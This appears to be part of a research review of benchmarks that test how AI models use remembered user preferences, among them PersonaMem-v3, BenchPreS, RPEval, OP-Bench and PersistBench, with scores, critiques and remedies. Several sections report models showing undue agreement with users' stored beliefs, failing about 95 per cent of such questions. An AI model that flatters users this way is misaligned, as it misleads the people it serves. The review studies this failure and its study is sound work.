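*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns found in real activity instead of invented changes of mind. Researchers at Meta and two universities published the benchmark in August 2026. It covers 200 users and more than a million timestamped actions on social media, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 inferred preferences from these actions, then invented names, jobs, messages, chatbot conversations and calendar entries to match.

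The benchmark separates lasting preferences, such as a hobby, from short-term intents tied to a trip, a purchase or another situation that ends. Both kinds need repeated evidence before they enter a user's profile. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a video, for half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term intent needs only three points because it has less time to build up evidence. Short-term intents also have an expected end date, after which the model should stop using them.

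The activity covers only 30 days, however, so a "long-term" preference may be an interest that lasted a month. Each user is also a composite of several people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's actions from the pool, so that no one's sequence can be traced. When an interest fades in such a history, one person may have lost interest, or the later actions may have come from someone else. The patterns are more realistic than those generated by a language model, but they are weak evidence of how often individuals' preferences change.

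The benchmark has 27 tasks in five groups: giving personalised answers, ranking posts, withholding personal information, carrying out tasks such as replying to a friend, and deciding when to contact the user unprompted. Jiang and colleagues tested eight combinations of a model and a way of accessing the history. Claude Opus 4.8, searching the files with Claude Code, had the best overall score, at 53.7 per cent. GPT-5.5, with the whole history in its input, scored 53.4 per cent. These scores date from mid-2026 and don't show what assistants can do now, because newer models have since replaced those tested.

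One task directly tests whether a model stops using a short-term preference after it expires.

| Model and access to the history | Score | Replies that used the expired preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, notes it wrote and revised itself | 80% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, whole history | 73% | not given |
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, searching files | 65–68% | 37–40% |
| GPT-5.5, facts retrieved by Mem0 | 57% | 51% |

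GPT-5.5 did best with its own notes, which it updated by adding, editing, removing and merging entries as it read the history. With these notes, it needed about 4,600 tokens per question, compared with 413,000 for the whole history. Mem0, which had helped with gradual clues in RealPref, did worst here. It retrieves facts that resemble the request, so it can retrieve an expired plan to take a cruise when the user asks about holidays.

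In the failed replies, models based their answers on old interests such as shipping a car, practising Spanish or making resin art. Some of these interests may not have expired, since a person can keep practising Spanish without liking posts about it. The task also covers only one kind of change. The runner should want hard plans again when her knee heals, but none of the tasks described in these four benchmarks centres on a lasting preference that is suspended and later resumes.

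When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.5's notes from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the share of facts that survived later revisions rose from 63 to 91 per cent. But whatever the limit, accuracy still fell by 7 to 10 points when the evidence came from the middle of the history. Among the systems that searched files, about half of all failures came from missing the relevant evidence or choosing the wrong item from what they had found.

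Scores were lowest on tasks that required a prediction or a decision to act. Models scored 25 to 35 per cent on ranking which post a user would engage with next, though a person's next click is partly unpredictable. They scored 8 to 13 per cent on warning users about likely mistakes, such as looking up a train to one airport when their flight left from another.

Using written notes instead of the whole history also affected how well models left out personal details that didn't belong in an answer. Across three such tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell from 75 to 71 per cent with notes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57 to 70. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in its notes as safe to use, while Gemini treats them more as background. A memory design that works well with one model may therefore need to be tested again with another.

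### Invented users, model judges and questions that give hints

The invented users in PersonaMem are unusually clear about their changes of mind. GPT-4o assigned their likes and dislikes at random, then wrote their conversations, in which it was told to include the reason for each change. Real users often don't give a reason, so changes may be easier to recognise in PersonaMem than in ordinary use.

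GPT-5.5 wrote much of PersonaMem-v3, checked its quality and was also one of the models tested, so the questions may suit the way it interprets users. In a final check, GPT-5.5 passed 96.6 per cent of the material, and Opus 4.8 agreed with its verdicts 89.1 per cent of the time. Two judges who each passed 96.6 per cent of items at random would agree more often, about 93 per cent of the time, so the agreement rate is little evidence that the two models found the same faults.

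RealPref has better evidence for its scoring, since Claude Sonnet 4's scores correlated at 0.88 with human scores on 100 replies. But the human judges were project members applying the same written criteria, so their agreement is evidence that the scores measure how well replies meet those criteria, not how much users would like them.

The benchmarks' criteria can conflict. RealPref gives its top awareness score only to replies that mention the user's preference, while PersonaMem-v3 counts a phrase such as "I know you like X" as a serious failure. A reply that began "Since you find gym routines boring" could do well on RealPref and badly on PersonaMem-v3.

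Many questions also contain cues that the user's history matters. In PrefEval, six models mostly failed to follow preferences in their own replies after ten turns, but chose the right option from four 42 to 74 per cent of the time. An option that fits the preference can prompt a model to use information it would not otherwise have used. MemUse, the Kyoto diary study, found a similar gap between recalling facts and using them in conversation. Open-ended requests without such cues are therefore the better test, because a user who asks what to do about a sore knee is unlikely to add that her training plan matters.

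## Tests of whether models know when to leave a preference out

Most benchmarks of changing preferences reward a model for using information about the user. Several others, published in 2025 and 2026, also test whether the model can leave out a preference that is still accurate but doesn't suit the occasion.

### Formal letters for people who like jokes

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages on behalf of ten invented users. Each user's profile has about 152 entries. Most are facts, such as the user's financial status, but five are preferences: a role for the model to adopt, a format, a tone, a marker such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. Each of the 39 writing tasks pairs a recipient with a purpose, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company.

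Ten profiles, 39 tasks and five preferences make 1,950 judgements. Three annotators determined in advance that 663 of these preferences belonged in the message and 1,287 did not. Bold text may suit a letter to the tax office, for example, but a humorous tone does not. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which preferences each message reflected. This gives two rates:

- **Wrongly applied:** of the preferences that should stay out, the share that the message reflects anyway.
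- **Rightly applied:** of the preferences that belong in the message, the share that it reflects.

A model that ignored the profile would score 0 per cent on both, and one that applied everything in it would score 100 per cent. The table shows scores for four of the largest models, first with a standard memory prompt and then with an added instruction to be selective.

| Model | Wrongly applied | Rightly applied | Wrongly applied, with instruction | Rightly applied, with instruction |
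| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. In the published examples, one loan application addresses the bank officer as "Financial Wizard", and a message to a lawyer about a dispute is written as a school newsletter. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors.

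The unsuitable preferences could also make the letters less effective. A judge model rated each letter from 1 to 5 on how well it achieved its purpose. Gemini's average fell from 4.86 without the preferences in memory to 3.75 with them, while GPT-5.2's stayed at about 4.9.

### What two extra sentences changed

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere, and that neither prompting nor reasoning fully solves the problem. Their prompt test supports a milder conclusion. The standard prompt, based on OpenAI's September 2025 memory template, included the instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The second prompt added two sentences instructing the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate the task's norms, without specifying which preferences those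 were.

Gemini's rate of wrongly applying preferences fell by 74 percentage points, while its rate of correctly applying them fell by less than 4. So Gemini must have been able to tell most unsuitable preferences from suitable ones, but it did not do so until instructed. GPT-5.2 wrongly applied preferences least often with the standard prompt, but more often than Gemini and Claude with the new one. Scores on the standard prompt may partly reflect how each model interprets a vague instruction.

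The conclusion fits DeepSeek better, which still applied 41 per cent of unsuitable preferences. For Gemini and Claude, the remaining rates are close to the limit of what the test can measure. The judgements of DeepSeek-R1, the judge model, differed from a human annotator's in 11 per cent of 300 checks, so some of the remaining errors may be misjudgements.

Yoon and colleagues also report that models which apply more suitable preferences apply more unsuitable ones. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, fits this pattern, applying only 50 per cent of suitable preferences and 38 per cent of unsuitable ones. But the four models in the table are within 1.4 points of each other in applying suitable preferences and 46 points apart in applying unsuitable ones, so a model can use a profile well without using it everywhere.

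Whether reasoning helped depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, two models applied more preferences when they reasoned first, both appropriate and inappropriate ones. In one published reasoning trace, the model goes through the preferences as a checklist and ticks off the sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker". With the added instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B applied more preferences correctly and fewer wrongly than the version without reasoning.

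### Knowing, deciding and writing

In September 2026, Jang and colleagues published tests of four open models on BenchPreS and on RPEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. They looked for where the failure occurs. A model has to know whether a preference fits the situation, decide whether to apply it, and write a reply that follows the decision.

The experiment had four conditions. The models either labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" without writing a message, wrote a message without labelling anything, did both in one reply, or labelled the preferences in a separate call and received the labels back before writing. The table gives results on BenchPreS. "Correct labels" is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model labelled "Suppress". "Leakage" is a judge model's score, from 1 to 10, for how much a message reflects preferences that should be left out of it.

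| Model | Correct labels, judging only | Correct labels, judging and writing | Leakage, writing only | Leakage, judging and writing | Leakage, separate calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

All four models could usually identify unsuitable preferences, but they included many in their messages when asked only to write. Jang and colleagues tested whether the models still had this knowledge during the writing task by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. They trained the probes on states from the judging task and tested them on states recorded while the model read the writing task's prompt. In the middle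 and later layers, the probes scored between 0.8 and 1.0, where 0.5 is chance. Probes retrained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5.

The information was therefore available before the model began to write. The model may not have used it, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the output. Jang and colleagues found no consistent link between a probe's confidence and whether the model itself chose the right label.

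They conclude that the models fail in deciding which preferences suit the situation. When models judged the preferences and wrote the message in one reply, they followed wrong labels more often than they disregarded correct ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This explanation fits the smallest model well, since it labelled only 19 per cent of unsuitable preferences correctly and reflected most of the unsuitable ones in its messages.

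It explains Gemma less well. Gemma still labelled 90 per cent correctly when it also had to write, and its leakage was only 1.8. In ordinary writing, leakage was 9.4. Slightly worse decisions can't account for so large a difference, so Gemma may not assess each preference at all unless the prompt makes it do so. The researchers could not observe its decisions in ordinary writing, because it stated no labels there.

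### How the task of answering shifts the decision

To find out why decisions got worse, Jang and colleagues compared their decision score, the log probability of "Apply" minus that of "Suppress", under three prompts. The model was told to give only labels in the first, labels and then the fixed phrase "Task completed." in the second, and labels and then a personalised answer in the third. They measured the scores before the model wrote any answer, so only the stated task could affect the scores.

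Mentioning the answer raised the average score in every case, by 1.3 to 5.2 on BenchPreS and 0.3 to 1.4 on RPEval. The fixed phrase raised it by 0.2 at most and sometimes lowered it. The increase therefore came from the task of answering rather than from having a second step.

The models could still largely distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Jang and colleagues measured this as the probability that a suitable preference scores higher than an unsuitable one. This probability never changed by more than 0.07, and 11 of the 12 changes were within the margin they had set for noise. Nine of the 12 were decreases, though, so the models may have become slightly worse at making the distinction.

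Such a shift can put a joke in the letter to the bank. The assistant is 70 per cent sure that the user would welcome a joke, which is a log-odds of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Under the rule that the threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, a joke in this letter needs at least log 9 = 2.20, so the assistant should leave it out. If the task of answering adds 1.5, the score rises to 2.35 and the assistant includes the joke. It then acts as if it were 91 per cent sure, although it has learned nothing new about the user or the bank.

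### Subtracting the shift

Jang and colleagues corrected the shift by estimating its average size for each model and dataset from a fifth of the examples, then subtracting that average from every decision score in the rest. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.5 from 2.35 returns the score to 0.85.

On BenchPreS, the share of unsuitable preferences labelled correctly rose from 15 to 71 per cent for the smallest model, from 62 to 85 for Ministral 14B, from 80 to 92 for Qwen and from 86 to 95 for Gemma. The effect on replies was smaller on RPEval. Where the profile stated preferences outright, leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points in three models and did not change in Gemma. The three models also labelled 3 to 5 per cent fewer of the suitable preferences correctly.

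The correction requires labelled examples and access to the model's output probabilities. It also doesn't raise the threshold when a mistake would be serious, so the model would still put the joke in the bank letter.

Separate calls are simpler and work with any model. On BenchPreS, they cut leakage to between 1.1 and 3.3, and the messages reflected suitable preferences at least as well as before in three models and almost exactly as well in Gemma. They helped less on RPEval when models had to infer preferences from past conversations. Leakage was still between 4.9 and 6.2, and both Ministral models leaked more than when they judged and wrote in one reply. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high did not help, and its leakage on BenchPreS stayed at about 8.

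### When the profile has nothing to do with the request

Formal letters are easy in one respect, because the recipient makes the norms obvious. RPEval, introduced in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, uses short everyday requests. In one, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help with sleep. The model has to label each preference "ignore", "support" or "dominate". People correctly identified 86 per cent of the preferences to ignore, while DeepSeek-V3 identified 38 per cent, GPT-4.1 28, GPT-5 12 and Qwen2.5-7B 6.

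The paper's results from four models don't establish its claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst of all. The low scores also seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, whose models correctly rejected 74 to 81 per cent of the unsuitable preferences stated in RPEval. That study used mostly newer models and merged "support" and "dominate" into one label, which may explain the difference. With three labels, an uncertain model may choose "support" as a compromise.

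*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a memory system selects the information. Its 1,700 questions cover irrelevant personal remarks, undue agreement and repetitive answers. In one question, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. On questions like this, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory. It scored 78 with a plain search of past conversations and 38 to 48 with three more elaborate memory systems. The memory system Mem0 brought in irrelevant memories even though it answered only 6 per cent of questions correctly on a separate recall test.

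Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 per cent across all models and memory systems. It is debatable whether all of that fall reflects worse answers. A third of the score depends on how varied the answers are to related questions about one of the user's interests, and two good answers to such questions may well resemble each other.

A preference can also depend on whom the user is working with. In an example from *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a researcher wants classical methods emphasised in papers with Dr Chen and computational methods in papers with Dr Park. The benchmark has 756 histories, each containing eight earlier conversations, from which the model has to work out which preference applies to a new request. Ten models were tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. No more than half of the details any model listed were correct, and none found more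 than 65 per cent of the correct details. Models that inferred preferences better also wrote replies that fitted those preferences better (a correlation of 0.76). The preferences are unusually elaborate, such as numbered "micro-steps" with checks after each section, so a model could recognise the right situation and still lose marks for an incomplete description.

### What the remedies gain and lose

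*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions designed to make them use memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. Failure rates ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, with a median of 53 per cent. These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for questions that caused failures and counted a model as failing a question if any of its three replies failed.

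GPT-5.2's rate was 4 per cent on PersistBench but 41 per cent on BenchPreS. PersistBench mostly checks whether facts about users and their interests appear in unrelated answers, while the BenchPreS profiles contain what look like instructions on how to write. A model may therefore be good at keeping such facts out and still follow a request to call someone "Rambo".

PersistBench also has 100 questions that require a stored memory, so it can show when a remedy works only by suppressing all memories. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a very simple remedy on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept every memory in the prompt but sorted the memories under headings such as "Health" and "Employment", and a model could add new headings.

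| Remedy | Improvement | Effect on useful memories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include only memories similar to the request (Hannoon and colleagues) | Irrelevant memories used: 56% → 24% | Useful memories missed: 23% → 71% |
| Let another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Irrelevant memories used: 50% → 31% | Useful memories missed: 19% → 27% |
| Sort memories under headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | Irrelevant memories used: 8.8 points lower | Useful memories missed: 23% → 21% |
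| Check or condense memories after retrieval (Hu and colleagues) | Score up to 20% better | Recall score up to 8.5% worse |

Filtering by similarity has the worst trade-off because it can miss relevant memories, as when a search for "sore knee" misses the runner's training plan. Headings are the only remedy in the table with no measured drawback, though the gain is modest. They work best when each memory clearly belongs to one area of life. The runner's injury is the best reason to change her hard training plan, but headings would put the injury under health and the plan under sport.

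None of these headings reduced undue agreement much. On questions where the user's stored beliefs could bias the answer, models failed about 96 per cent of the time with a plain list and about 95 per cent with headings.

RPEval's remedy, RP-Reasoner, has a model predict what the user would have typed if they had wanted a given preference applied, and compares this with what they did type. For example, someone who wanted sleep audio with a strong rhythm would probably have mentioned the rhythm. The method also considers how plausible each intention is given the user's history. When requests came with several preferences, it raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 40 to 52 per cent and lowered the average severity of errors from 3.5 to 2.5 on a five-point scale.

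The paper also reports that RP-Reasoner fixed about 80 per cent of failures collected from a large commercial assistant. Its gain over an ordinary prompt was smaller, since the ordinary prompt handled every preference correctly in 48 per cent of these cases and RP-Reasoner did so in 73 per cent. Adding a reminder to consider whether each preference applied reduced the ordinary prompt's result to 13 per cent. A similar instruction had worked very well on BenchPreS, so developers can't assume that an instruction that helps in one setting will help in another.

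*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for checking retrieved facts one by one. The model must judge whether leaving a fact out would make the reply worse, and being on the same topic is not enough reason to include it. In a close call, the model should keep the fact, which is reasonable for a casual chat but too permissive for the letter to the bank.

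### Clear cases and disputed ones

Three of BenchPreS's authors annotated its cases, and they kept only those on which all three agreed. They also dropped ten of 49 possible writing tasks, including a negotiation with a former partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. These exclusions make the scoring more reliable but remove the cases in which an assistant would have most reason to be unsure. The 1,950 judgements are also far from independent, because they draw on only 50 user preferences, five from each of ten profiles. Norms differ between cultures too, and OP-Bench covers only English.

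*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) had 87 users judge answers to their own questions. The participants extracted a profile and recent questions from their ChatGPT accounts. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with relevant memories and once without. They saw the two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

| Instruction about memories | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
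| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use only if they clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Heavier use of memory was less popular, though 821 judgements split three ways are too few to establish small differences. Averaging also obscures differences between models. With the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory from Claude (48 per cent to 37) and GPT-5.2 (44 to 35), but preferred Gemini's answers without it (60 to 31). The researchers chose questions where memory made a substantial difference, so the results do not represent typical requests.

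Model judges were poor substitutes for these users. On the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, GPT-5.2 picked the same answer 58 per cent of the time, barely better than always choosing the answer without memory (55 per cent). It favoured the answer with memory in 67 per cent of pairs, while users did so in 45 per cent. Judges in BenchPreS had the easier task of detecting whether a message reflected a preference. A judge asked which reply is better may reward the fault that these benchmarks try to measure, which is using a preference where it does not belong.

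A small statistical model trained on the users' choices predicted 73 per cent of them correctly. People were about as consistent with themselves. When ten participants repeated the task three days later, they made the same choice in 74 per cent of the pairs on which they had felt strongly. Developers could use such a model to train assistants to be more selective, but this is left to future work. But the model's two strongest predictors were extra headings and greater length, so an assistant trained on it might learn to write longer answers as well as to leave memories out.
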